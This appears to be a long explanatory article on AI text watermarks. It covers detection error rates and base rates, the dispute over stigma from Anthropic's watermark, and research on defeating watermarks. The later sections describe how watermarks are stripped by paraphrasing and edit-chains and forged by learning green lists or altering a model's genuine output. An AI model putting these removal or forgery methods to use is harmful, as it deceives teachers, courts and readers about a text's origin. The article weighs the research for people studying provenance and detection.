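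The tests used different models, subjects and watermark strengths, any of which can change the detection rate considerably, so these results do not mean that OpenAI understated the performance of its own watermark. The software that runs the model can also have a large effect. When a small model drafted the text for the large one, SynthID-Text's detection rate in Meta's test fell from 89 to 50 percent. TextGrain's fell to 67 percent, or to 84 percent with OpenAI's slower method of combining the two models.

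As of mid-August, Anthropic had published nothing on its watermark's false positives or misses, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). Anthropic's support page, which now covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists the watermark's limitations but gives no percentages. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, so Meta's results are the nearest thing to an estimate. But their range of 50 to 89 percent is wide, and Claude's settings are not public.

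### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are wrong depends partly on the base rate, which is the proportion of tested texts that carry the watermark. A false positive rate of 1 percent therefore does not mean that 1 percent of flags are wrong.

Suppose a detector with OpenAI's rates for psychology checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens each. If 100 of the essays carry the watermark, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the other 900, so about 90 percent of its flags are correct. If only 10 essays carry the watermark, it flags 8 of them and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of its flags are wrong, even though its error rates are the same.

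| Watermarked essays in 1,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The third row uses an invented detection rate of 20 percent to show what could happen with low-entropy text such as mathematics homework. Low entropy makes detectors miss more watermarked text. It also makes their flags less trustworthy, because false flags continue at the same rate while correct ones become rarer. The last row uses the rates from Meta's test. Making false positives ten times rarer almost exactly offsets watermarked essays being ten times rarer.

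In all four rows, a flag multiplies the odds that a text carries the watermark by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. With 10 watermarked essays in 1,000, the odds start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 80, which makes them 80 to 99.

A watermark by itself gives the probability that a text without the watermark would score as high as the tested text by chance. This number is called a p-value, and Mistral's detector reports it. Anthropic writes that someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude", which is a different number. Calculating it also requires an estimate of how common Claude's text is among the texts in question. A teacher and a spam investigator would make very different estimates, so they could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same score.

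False positives also accumulate with repeated testing. A cautious school might run ten providers' detectors in turn. If each has a false positive rate of 1 percent and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags an honest essay is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 percent. Of 1,000 honest essays, about 96 would get a flag from somebody. To bring the total back down to 1 percent, each detector would have to run at about 0.1 percent, and would miss more watermarked text as a result. Testing the same person repeatedly has a similar effect. A pupil who hands in twenty honest essays in a year has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag from a single detector. OpenAI raised the problem of volume in August 2024, according to The Decoder (2024).

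### Processed, written, passed off, untrustworthy

A correct flag is direct evidence only that the model processed at least some of the words. Many readers may also conclude that the model wrote the text, that a person passed off the model's work as their own, or that the text is untrustworthy. How much the flag supports each of these conclusions depends on the case.

If a pupil writes a 1,000-word essay and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, perhaps 40 of the essay's roughly 1,330 tokens will be the model's corrections. If the watermark signal were as strong as in OpenAI's psychology passages, the detector would flag such an essay about 2 percent of the time, hardly more often than an essay no model had seen. Even that estimate is high, because fixing an error such as a missing comma gives the model little choice of tokens, and the watermark depends on that choice.

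Several accounts of the watermark get this case wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their press releases could stamp them with an AI signature. The risk is small for a light clean-up but real for a translation, which gives the detector as much evidence as a press release that Claude invented. It is fair to say that Claude wrote the translation's wording, but the staff supplied the facts and the argument and decided to publish.

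The hardest case is a human draft that a model has heavily edited. If the model replaces half the words of the 1,000-word essay with its own, the detector flags the essay about 96 percent of the time, nearly as often as it would flag a fully generated one. A fully generated essay on the same subject would get a higher score, but the score alone can't show how much the model contributed, because it also depends on how much choice the model had in its words. A fully generated essay on a subject that leaves half as much signal per token would score the same as the half-edited one.

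Anthropic states that the watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's report, told 樊 the same about textGrain. The detector measures only the statistical relationship between the words and the key, not which words carry the important ideas. A model could therefore leave a very clear watermark by polishing forty pages of someone else's argument, but no detectable trace if it supplied a paper's central argument in two sentences.

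Conversely, a detector would probably miss the watermark in a short email, even if a chatbot wrote all of it. In a 60-word reply, about 80 tokens, it would find the watermark only about 37 percent of the time, and less often if the reply consists mostly of stock phrases.

Whether someone passed off the model's work as their own depends on what they told their readers and what the rules allowed. An essay translated by a model might be acceptable in a history class and cheating in a French class, even with the same watermark. A detected watermark also does not show that the person who submitted the text used the model. They may have copied a paragraph from a website without knowing that a model wrote it, which could be a different kind of misconduct.

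The watermark is also a poor guide to whether a text is true. Names, dates and figures tend to leave little choice of wording, so the words that make a text true or false often carry the weakest watermark. An accurate summary and a fabricated news story can produce the same score.

### Why the absence of a flag proves little

For a single model, a negative result is some evidence that a text lacks the watermark, but a flag is much stronger evidence that it has one. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, a negative result divides the odds that the text carries the watermark by about 5, while a flag multiplies them by 80. If the detection rate is 95 percent, a negative result divides the odds by about 20 and a flag multiplies them by 95.

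People can easily overestimate what the absence of a flag shows. In the example where 100 of 1,000 essays are watermarked, 911 essays get no flag, and 20 of those carry the watermark. A teacher who trusts every unflagged essay will therefore be right 98 percent of the time, but a teacher who trusted all 1,000 without running the detector would be right 90 percent of the time.

Anthropic calls a detected mark a "not fully conclusive" signal and warns that the lack of one does not rule out AI involvement. It says the passage may be very short, or the text may come from a model released before Anthropic added the watermark. Somebody may also have paraphrased the text, translated it or mixed it with other writing, changes that the next section examines. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may also be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or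 either of two other settings that control word choice.

The calculation above covers only one provider's watermark. Anyone who wants to avoid a flag can choose a model without a watermark, so texts by people with the strongest motive to hide their use of AI are overrepresented among those that pass. The absence of a flag therefore could not establish human authorship even if every provider's detector were perfect. Establishing authorship would take evidence about how the person wrote the text.

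### Comparison with style-based detectors

Fairoze, Garg and Jha, who work on cryptographic watermarks, argued that style-based detectors must make more errors as models improve, because developers design models to produce text that people cannot distinguish from human writing.

The best recent evidence on detectors comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which compared three commercial tools, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. The human and AI-generated texts varied in topic, length and the model used. The commercial tools did better than the open-source one, and Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed AI text, whichever model had written it. Its performance largely held up on passages of under 50 words and on AI text reworded by "humanizer" tools to evade detection. The other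 detectors' results on such passages varied from case to case.

Jabarian and Imas also suggest a way to choose a detector. An institution first sets the highest rate of false accusations it will tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then compares how much AI text each tool finds within that limit. At a cap of 0.5 percent, only Pangram still detected AI text accurately.

The best style-based detector looks better on these figures than a watermark detector that misses a fifth of 200-token passages. It can also flag a short email that doesn't contain enough text for a watermark detector. But the test dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

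A watermark's false positive rate follows from the keyed random numbers, so it is the same for every style of writing as long as the detector handles repeated phrases properly, whereas a style-based detector's rate is measured on a particular collection of texts. Li Chen and Kim point out that style-based tools offer no mathematical guarantee and that their errors depend on style, topic and length, so the low rate Pangram achieved in Chicago may not hold for legal contracts or eighteenth-century sermons.

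A detector's accuracy may not hold for old novels. *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) describes running Herman Melville's 1851 novel through the detector Pangram in blocks, after which 44 percent of the book counted as AI-generated. This was one informal run by a consultant, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. But it illustrates how a tool with excellent average results can fail badly on a kind of text that its test set did not represent.

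Earlier style-based detectors flagged non-native writers of English too often, and a low overall false positive rate does not show that the problem has gone away. If non-native writers made up 2 percent of a test set and a detector wrongly flagged a fifth of their texts, they would add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, and the detector could still meet a cap of 0.5 percent. An institution with many such writers would need to know the rate for that group.

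A watermark avoids the statistical bias against non-native speakers but may still burden them. In 2024 OpenAI worried that its watermark could unfairly affect non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English, The Decoder reported. The flags would be correct in that case, so reducing the false positive rate would not remove the unfairness, which would come from how others react to the flags.

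Style-based detectors are already in wider public use than watermark detectors. Axios reports that the publishing platform Substack has built in Pangram's style-based tools. An institution could use both kinds of detector, since style and watermark are separate evidence, but their agreement still wouldn't show whether AI had ghostwritten the text or translated it.

### The stigma dispute

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users worried more about how people would interpret correct flags than about false positives. Monash Lens reports that many cancelled their subscriptions. One wrote on Reddit that they had supplied the instructions, the context, the decisions and countless refinements, and that Claude had only been the tool. Another commenter replied that the only reason to object to a watermark was to deceive people.

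A lecturer in India, writing in The Jakarta Post, made the fullest case for the protesters. The watermark classes text as machine-made whether it came from a one-line prompt or from months of human-directed drafting, and Anthropic offers no way to switch it off. The lecturer argues that AI companies have erased human authors twice, first by training models on human writing, much of it without consent or payment, and now by marking the work people do with those models as not quite their own.

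Other objections concern what the watermark contains. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, worried that private thoughts would leave a digital trail, The Next Web reports. Simon Smith, who runs generative AI at a health agency, asked whether a grammar check would now make a text count as AI-authored. Anthropic has answered both fairly well. It says the watermark holds no information about the user or the conversation, and a grammar check will most likely leave nothing to detect.

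People usually answer the complaint about stigma by blaming those who misread the mark. Erz (2026), in *On AI Text Watermarking*, argues that many critics misunderstand either the effect of watermarking or the purpose of the law. A Monash Lens article by a philosopher accepts that the users have a point but looks to social norms for the remedy. A scientist who has Claude put their own findings into fluent English has done nothing wrong, and neither has a philosopher who takes its advice on copy-editing. Submitting an unedited chatbot essay for a grade is different. The article suggests asking whose ideas, perspectives and values are driving the writing.

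Part of the disagreement is about what writing is. 404 Media attacked Anthropic for treating the choice between "overcast" and "grey" as low-stakes, as though writers did not care about such choices. But anyone who thinks writing is mainly choosing words should find a watermark quite informative, since it records that a model chose many of them. The Reddit user's complaint makes sense if authorship instead lies in the ideas and direction, and writers can delegate the wording. Critics can hold either view, but it is hard to use both to criticize the same watermark.

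Some defenders of the watermark also claim too much for it. Aadit Sheth, who runs a company that writes for executives, argued that audiences should be able to tell whether the words they read reflect a person's thinking, but a watermark cannot show this. The scientist's paper carries the mark even though it reflects the scientist's thinking, and a bland post copied from an unmarked model has no mark.

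It was foreseeable that readers would misread detection results, so the complaint stands even though the technology is not at fault. Willison (2024) quotes a newspaper report on an OpenAI survey from April 2023, in which 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. People worldwide nevertheless supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one. An organisation that gives teachers or editors a detector can expect some of them to treat a flag as proof, whatever the documentation says.

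The Jakarta Post's lecturer wants a graded account of human involvement to replace the single mark. Current watermarks cannot supply one because their score combines the model's share of the words with how freely it could choose them, which is also why heavy editing looks like writing. A record of drafts and revisions could do better, but writers would have to keep it and show it to others, which is much more intrusive than a watermark. 樊's report recommends that schools and newsrooms use a flag only to start a review by a person, and that they use detectors cautiously on short or mathematical texts. The reviewer can then ask the writer for notes and earlier drafts, or for an explanation of the argument.

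## Whether a watermark survives editing and removal

Most people who edit generated text want to make it better, shorter or more like their own writing, and any damage to the watermark is accidental. That loss matters mainly to honest users, such as a newsroom that wants to track which drafts came from a model. Other people edit the text to remove the watermark, which matters when they are trying to deceive someone.

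Anthropic expects at least part of Claude's watermark to survive light editing, but not a complete rewrite that replaces every word. It adds that a text rewritten that thoroughly is arguably no longer AI-generated. This is fair if a person rewrote it, but another language model can do the same in seconds, and the resulting text is still AI-generated.

### How edits dilute the signal

In a green-list scheme where each list depends on the previous token, replacing one word spoils the evidence from at least two tokens. The new token is green only by chance, and it also changes the list that the detector uses for the next token. The detector in effect scores pairs of adjacent tokens, and a pair keeps its evidence only if both tokens are unchanged.

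The earlier example of a 200-token text had 130 green tokens, or 65 percent, and a z of 4.2. Suppose an editor replaces a quarter of the words, scattered evenly through the text, and count each word as one token. The share of pairs that stay intact is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 percent. Of the 112.5 intact pairs, 65 percent are still green, which makes 73.1. The other 87.5 are green half the time, which adds 43.8. The expected total is 116.9, so

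z = (116.9 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 2.4

Unmarked text scores as high as the edited text about once in 120 times, and as high as the original about once in 100,000. A detector with a threshold of 4 would nearly always miss the edited text. A detector with a threshold of 2.33, which gives a false positive rate of 1 percent, would flag it about half the time.

The loss is greater when each choice depends on more of the preceding text. If someone changes a share f of the tokens and each choice depends on h earlier ones, the share of the evidence that survives is

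(1 − f)^(h + 1)

With three earlier tokens and a quarter of the words changed, this is 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, and the expected z falls to 1.3.

The location of the edits also matters. If an editor replaces a single block of 50 tokens and leaves the other 150 alone, z falls only to about 3.2. If they delete the block instead, z falls to about 3.7. Cutting a paragraph therefore weakens the watermark much less than polishing every sentence. Pasting the untouched 200 tokens into a 1,000-token article written by a person lowers the score for the whole article to about 1.9. A detector that also tests passages separately could still find them, but the extra tests increase the chance of a false positive.

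A longer text can make up for the loss. When 56 percent of the evidence per token survives, the detector needs about 3.2 times as many tokens to reach the original score, or roughly 630 instead of 200.

### Measured results for light editing

OpenAI tested textGrain by replacing words with synonyms in 400-token texts. According to 樊, the detector found the watermark in 92 percent of the unedited texts, 66 percent of those with 10 percent of their words replaced, and 17 percent of those with 25 percent replaced. Rijo gives the target false positive rate as 1 percent.

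The dilution formula comes close to these figures. A detection rate of 92 percent at that false positive rate means that the scores of marked texts lie about 3.7 standard deviations above the unmarked average. Shrinking that distance according to the formula gives these detection rates:

| | 10% of words changed | 25% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated, one earlier token | 76% | 41% |
| Calculated, two earlier tokens | 65% | 23% |
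| Calculated, three earlier tokens | 55% | 13% |
| Measured by OpenAI | 66% | 17% |

The match does not show how many earlier tokens textGrain uses. Replacing words with synonyms probably damages the watermark more than replacing words at random, because words with synonyms are the ones where the model had a real choice, and those carry most of the watermark.

Other watermarks have held up much better against light editing. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, a paper from Meta, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) had a small open model answer 1,000 everyday questions in about 360 tokens each and set a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Changing 10 percent of the words removed Aaronson's watermark from only 1.5 percent of the answers, and a green-list watermark from 8.6 percent. Dividing the signal between two keys raised those figures to 6.7 and 34 percent.

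Whether a watermark survives editing depends in large part on how strong it was to begin with. Suppose a text starts ten standard deviations above the unmarked average and each choice depends on three earlier tokens. After a 10 percent edit, it keeps 66 percent of its signal and stands at 6.6, far above the 3.09 needed for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. A text that starts at 3.7 falls to 2.4 and usually escapes detection. A provider can strengthen its watermark to make it more robust to editing, but this reduces the variety of the model's answers.

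*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* derives how much of a watermark must survive human editing for any detector to find it in a very long text. If the text is equally unpredictable throughout, the smallest detectable share shrinks with the square root of the length, so in a text 100 times as long, only a tenth of that share has to survive. This holds for both Aaronson's scheme and textGrain, up to constant factors, but the schemes differ when the text is predictable. In a 10,000-token document where the model departs from its most likely token about one time in ten, roughly 3 percent of the watermark would have to survive under Aaronson's scheme and 10 percent under textGrain with a table of fixed size. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two schemes.

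### Paraphrase and translation

Watermarks survived paraphrasing fairly well in early tests. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed the green-list scheme, had people and language models reword marked text. Paraphrases tended to keep short fragments of the original, and the detector could combine the evidence from those fragments. After thorough paraphrasing by people, it needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

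Watermarks did much worse in later tests. When Milis and colleagues had a small language model reword whole answers, Aaronson's watermark disappeared from 70 percent of them and the green-list watermark from 90 percent. With two keys, the figures were 82 and 95 percent. The model had no access to the detector. The text changed by about 0.05 on an automatic measure of similarity, where 0 means no change, but no people checked whether the answers were still as good.

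*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examines whether watermarks could serve as evidence in an investigation. Paraphrasing removed every mark initially detected under two schemes, including the green-list one, and 58 of 59 under a research toolkit's version of SynthID. But the toolkit version had detected only 20 percent of the marked texts before paraphrasing, because most of its marks were too faint. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts that had never carried a watermark. The toolkit version's results are therefore a poor guide to how well the watermark in Gemini or Claude survives. The paper also cites an independent test from 2025 in which SynthID's detection rate was 50 percent after paraphrasing and 23 percent after translation.

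The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible. Milis and colleagues' answers were less than half as long as the 800 tokens that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector needed, and a few of their watermarks still survived. A reworded report of several thousand words might still contain enough watermarked fragments to be detected, but a reworded email or social media post almost certainly won't.

### Detection as models write more like people

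Researchers have offered two arguments that better engineering alone may not prevent these losses.

Sadasivan and colleagues made the earlier one in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). They compare the probabilities with which a model and a human population produce each possible text. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. They prove that for any detector, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one is at most

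1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Random guessing gives a detector an area under the ROC curve of 0.5. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, even the best possible detector can score no higher than 0.595. As models learn to write more like people, TV shrinks and the best possible score approaches 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text grows with the amount of text, so longer samples can restore detection. Unless the two kinds of text are exactly alike, enough independent samples from the same source will separate them. For example, a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after a single toss. After 400 tosses, the expected numbers of heads are 220 and 200, which are two standard deviations apart,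 and after 1,600 tosses they are four apart. This helps someone investigating an account with thousands of posts, but not a teacher with one essay.

Sadasivan and colleagues' bound is mainly a problem for style-based detectors. A watermark deliberately creates a difference that anyone with the key can measure, and this difference does not shrink when the model learns to write more like a person. The bound becomes a problem for watermarks only after rewording has erased most of the pattern, so it still matters how easily someone can erase it.

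### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible, even when the provider keeps the key and the method secret.

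Someone removing a watermark needs to preserve the quality of the text, but not its meaning. For a pupil with a watermarked essay, any other essay that would get the same grade is just as useful, even if it isn't a paraphrase.

The proof has three premises. First, the remover can tell whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the original did. Second, the remover can make small changes that each have some minimum chance of preserving quality. This chance can be low, because the remover can reject any change that makes the text worse. Third, a long enough series of acceptable changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and the result eventually stops depending on where the series began, a property mathematicians call mixing.

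If these assumptions hold, the final text is independent of the key, because the key influenced only the original answer and the series of changes has removed any dependence on that answer. The detector will therefore flag the final text no more often than any other unmarked text. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, removal succeeds 99 percent of the time. The provider can't prevent this by designing a better pattern, because the proof applies to any pattern. A low false positive rate also guarantees that most good answers are unmarked, so there are many unmarked texts the remover could end up with.

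Adding a watermark and removing one both depend on a prompt having more than one good answer. If only one answer is correct, any change makes it worse. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit on removal but point out that such an answer cannot carry a watermark either.

They also tried the approach on three watermarks applied to a small open model. Average detection scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for green lists, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant with a fixed list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better. Its average ratings were between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference.

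### Do the premises hold?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument on three watermarks: green lists and two later schemes designed to survive paraphrase.

Language models proved unreliable judges of edit quality when tested against 795 human comparisons of edited texts with their originals. The best model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, was 77 percent. About a quarter of the edits it approved had made the text worse. Someone removing a watermark who relies on such a judge for hundreds of steps will accumulate bad edits.

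This weakens the argument as it applied to automated removal in early 2025. Language models have improved much since then, and Harel-Canada and colleagues expected that better judges could change their results. A person with a single essay can also read it, so the first premise is safest for the pupil and weakest for someone who wants to remove watermarks from thousands of articles without looking at them.

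Small changes can preserve a text's quality, but it is doubtful that a series of them could turn any good text into any other without losing quality along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of two good answers to a request for a story, one resembling *Star Wars* and the other *The Lord of the Rings*. Changing one into the other a few words at a time would probably produce some incoherent mixtures, which a strict judge of quality would reject.

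Even within an island, edited texts could still be traced to their originals. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt and edited one of them step by step, with up to 1,000 steps when the edits changed single words. They then asked a language model which of the two answers the edited text came from. The model was right in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models correctly identified the source in the rest. The third premise looks false, at least over this number of steps.

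Mixing is sufficient for removing a watermark but not necessary. A story about a smuggler and a princess is still recognisably the same story after somebody has reworded every sentence, yet the word choices that carried the watermark may be gone. The remover only has to leave the small set of marked texts, and there may be plenty of unmarked ones that rewording can reach.

The removal rates are therefore more informative than the test of origins. On average, the attempts removed the watermark 26 percent of the time. Human reviewers judged about 60 percent of the successful results they read to be worse than the originals, which reduced the average to 10 percent. This average covers 21 combinations of a watermark and a removal method, including methods that hardly ever worked. Someone trying to remove a watermark would sensibly use the method that worked best. After human review, the best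 method's success rate was 23 percent against green lists, and 18 and 49 percent against the two newer schemes. The reviewers were ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts per combination, so all of these figures are rough.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that watermarks are far more robust than the theory suggests. That was a reasonable reading in 2025, but Milis and colleagues' removal rates of 70 to 95 percent are hard to reconcile with it. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if the text scored within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text, while at Milis and colleagues' false positive rate, a score within about three is enough to escape detection. Harel-Canada and colleagues also had people check the quality of the results, which Milis and colleagues did not. These differences probably explain part of the gap. Still, detectors in real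 use need low false positive rates, which make watermarks easier to remove.

Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help people who remove watermarks more than the providers who add them. Better models can judge quality more accurately and reword text with less damage, and both improvements seem to be happening already. Better models can also satisfy more detailed requests, which leave fewer acceptable answers and therefore less room for a watermark.

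### Designs meant to survive rewriting

Some researchers have responded by attaching the watermark to meaning instead of individual words. A program called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The scheme divides the space of possible meanings into regions, selects some in advance, and steers the model toward sentences that fall in them. To test a text, the detector encodes its sentences and counts how many fall in the selected regions. Replacing "overcast" with "grey" barely changes a sentence's meaning, so the sentence usually stays in its region.

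Most tests of such schemes reworded one sentence at a time. According to *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), these tests are too easy, because someone rewriting a whole text can also reorder, split or merge sentences. A merged sentence differs in meaning from either of its parts and may fall in another region. The paper adds three mechanisms to an existing scheme to handle such changes and, as its title indicates, scores units smaller than a sentence.

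A detector also has less evidence when the watermark is on whole sentences, because a 400-token answer may contain only 20 of them. If half the regions are selected, an unmarked text has about a one in a million chance of having all 20 sentences in them. If rewriting leaves only 15 there, the chance of an unmarked text having at least that many is 2 percent. Li Xiang of the textGrain team told 樊 that watermarking at the level of meaning and combining several statistical signals in the detector are both promising, but that both face real technical difficulties.

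*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves that, under a suitable cryptographic assumption, an undetectable watermark can survive any edits an adversary chooses, as long as they affect no more than a fixed share of the text and the text has enough entropy throughout. Because this is a weak watermark, the result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, whose remover may change as much as they like. But the guaranteed share is tiny, because it depends on the seventh power of a number α that is tied to the minimum entropy. Halving α makes the share about 128 times smaller, and at α = 0.1 the seventh power is one in ten million, before factors that the theorem does not specify. Such a guarantee is possible in principle, but nobody could rely on it when a user rewrites a paragraph.

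Other designers do not try to stop heavy rewriting. *Look It Up* (2026), which proposes a watermark for short texts produced in large numbers, considers only edits to at most 10 percent of the tokens. It excludes heavy paraphrasing by another model because anyone who can do that can often use the same model to write unmarked text. This is a good reason not to expect too much from paraphrase-resistant watermarks. Someone whose unmarked model is nearly as good as the marked one can use it from the start, so removal is worth the trouble only when the marked model writes something the unmarked one cannot.

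### Determined and casual users

Some critics think this makes text watermarks pointless. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that even a fairly weak unmarked model can strip a watermark by paraphrasing, because the pattern consists of subtle choices of vocabulary. Willison argued in 2024 that someone determined to cheat could choose one of the many models without a watermark, so marking ChatGPT's text would be ineffective and would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. More providers mark their text now, but his point still applies as long as good unmarked models are available.

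Zhang and colleagues proved the impossibility theorem, but they still think weak watermarks can be useful. They mention keeping generated text out of training data, tracing the exact text a model produced, and making it more expensive or inconvenient to cheat or spread misinformation. Li similarly told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful in practice against people who copy and paste a model's output unchanged, and that it does little against careful rewriting.

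These positions agree on almost all the facts and differ mostly about who causes the harm. Suppose 1,000 generated articles are in circulation, each 400 tokens long. Publishers post 900 of them exactly as the model wrote them and 80 after changing a tenth of the words, while someone has deliberately removed the watermark from the other 20. At OpenAI's detection rates, the detector finds 828 of the unedited articles and about 53 of the edited ones, or 88 percent of all the articles. This is a good result if the harm comes from the volume of careless text, but not if it comes from fraud in the 20 articles without a watermark, because the detector finds none of them.

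The argument that watermarks are pointless holds only if the people who do the most damage will take a little trouble to remove them. Organised deceivers very plausibly will, since rewording adds little to the cost of a campaign. Someone who fills a website with generated articles to earn a little from advertising is less likely to, because they have no reason to care whether a detector can recognise the text.

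The case for watermarks being useful depends on most people continuing to leave them in place, and this could change. If schools or search engines begin to penalise marked text, many casual users will have a reason to remove the watermark, and they will need no skill to do so once someone releases an easy tool. The thousands of endorsements for a removal tool after Anthropic's announcement suggest that there would be demand. Watermarks are likely to stay informative longest in uses that matter little to the person publishing the text, such as filtering training data.

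Ordinary editing makes watermark detection less fair as well as less accurate. The watermark usually survives if someone pastes in a chatbot's answer unread. It is usually lost if they check the answer and rewrite a quarter of it, or if they run it through another company's paraphrasing software to avoid getting caught. A detector then finds no watermark in either text, so its result doesn't distinguish careful editing from cheating.

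## Forged watermarks and who may use the detector

Forging a watermark makes the detector attribute a text to a company whose model did not write it. Forgery does more damage to watermarks as evidence than removing them to hide a text's origin, because a flag is useful evidence only while outsiders cannot produce the pattern.

Suppose someone publishes a 200-token article claiming that a named surgeon often operated while drunk, and the article carries an AI company's watermark. The surgeon sues for libel. If the court trusts the watermark, the company may have to defend words its model never wrote. But if the court knows that watermarks are easy to forge, the company can call any watermark forged, even one on a libel its model did write.

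Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, expects lawyers to cite removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks as any kind of proof, often before judges with no budget for forensic experts or training in the subject. Forgery tools would give those lawyers a better argument, since a removal tool can't put a watermark into a text.

### Altering a genuine text

The easiest forgery requires no knowledge of the watermark. The company's model would probably refuse to write the libel, but it will write a flattering profile of the surgeon, which might include the sentence "She never operated after drinking." The forger changes "never" to "often" and publishes it. In a green-list scheme, this edit spoils the evidence from two of the 200 tokens. The score of the text with 130 green tokens falls from 4.24 to about 4.20, still above the threshold of 4.

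Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tested whether a watermark survives edits that change a passage's meaning, using a small open model with a green-list watermark. They asked GPT-4 to make watermarked passages false, or reverse their meaning, by changing fewer than three words. The detector still flagged 94 percent of the altered passages. The researchers read 100 of these and found that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. In a cruder test, they inserted offensive words at random and could add about 40 to the typical 200-token passage before the detector stopped flagging it.

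Pang and colleagues conclude that robustness conflicts with resistance to this kind of forgery. A watermark that survives a newsroom's corrections also survives the change from "never" to "often", while one that breaks when a single word changes would disappear in ordinary editing.

They suggest adding a digital signature that any edit invalidates. An intact watermark with a broken signature would then indicate that somebody had changed a model's text. This would help the company in the libel case, but only if the signature was still attached to the article. If a forger left it out, the court would have only the watermark as evidence.

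The detector is working correctly here, since the model wrote 199 of the 200 tokens. Anthropic warns that people may modify marked content, excerpt it or combine it with other material after Claude has processed it. To prove that someone had altered the text, a company would have to find the original answer in its logs, if it had kept them.

### Learning a company's watermark

A forger who wants to write the whole article needs to imitate the watermark. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) shows how to do this without the key. The forger sends the company's model many harmless prompts and looks for words that follow certain other words more often than they do in unmarked text. If "overcast" follows "cold and" unusually often, it is probably on the green list in that context. The forger then has an open-weight model with few safeguards write the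 libel, while raising the probability of the words that seem to be green.

The prompts cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices. For that one-time expense, the forger could produce any number of texts, and over 80 percent of attempts succeeded against leading green-list schemes of the time. The same knowledge helps the forger remove a watermark, by favouring words that are not on the green list.

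SynthID-Text proved much harder to imitate. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024), the same group ran the attack on a small open model with Google's published settings. A forgery counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the text as good and the detector flagged it at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The attack used 30,000 answers to learn the watermark, and 4 percent of its forgeries succeeded.

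The test also showed how much each design feature reduced forgery. The attack succeeded 82 percent of the time against a green-list scheme. Making each choice depend on more of the preceding text cut that rate to 15 percent, tournament sampling then cut it to 9 percent, and masking repeated contexts cut it to 4 percent. But when the researchers tripled the number of answers to 90,000, or about 72 million tokens, the rate rose to 15 percent. They had not adapted their attack to SynthID-Text, so a specialised one might do better.

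The longer context that provides this resistance also makes the watermark easier to remove, because each edit destroys more of the evidence. In the same tests, ordinary paraphrasing software removed SynthID-Text's watermark more than 90 percent of the time from texts of about 1,000 tokens. Pang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a provider switches among several keys. For a green-list scheme, forgery by learning succeeded 91 percent of the time with one key, 13 percent with three and almost never with more than seven. But someone who repeatedly asks a model with several keys the same question can average out the keys' effects and reconstruct the model's unmarked probabilities. This removed the watermark 36 percent of the time with three keys and over 97 percent with more than seven.

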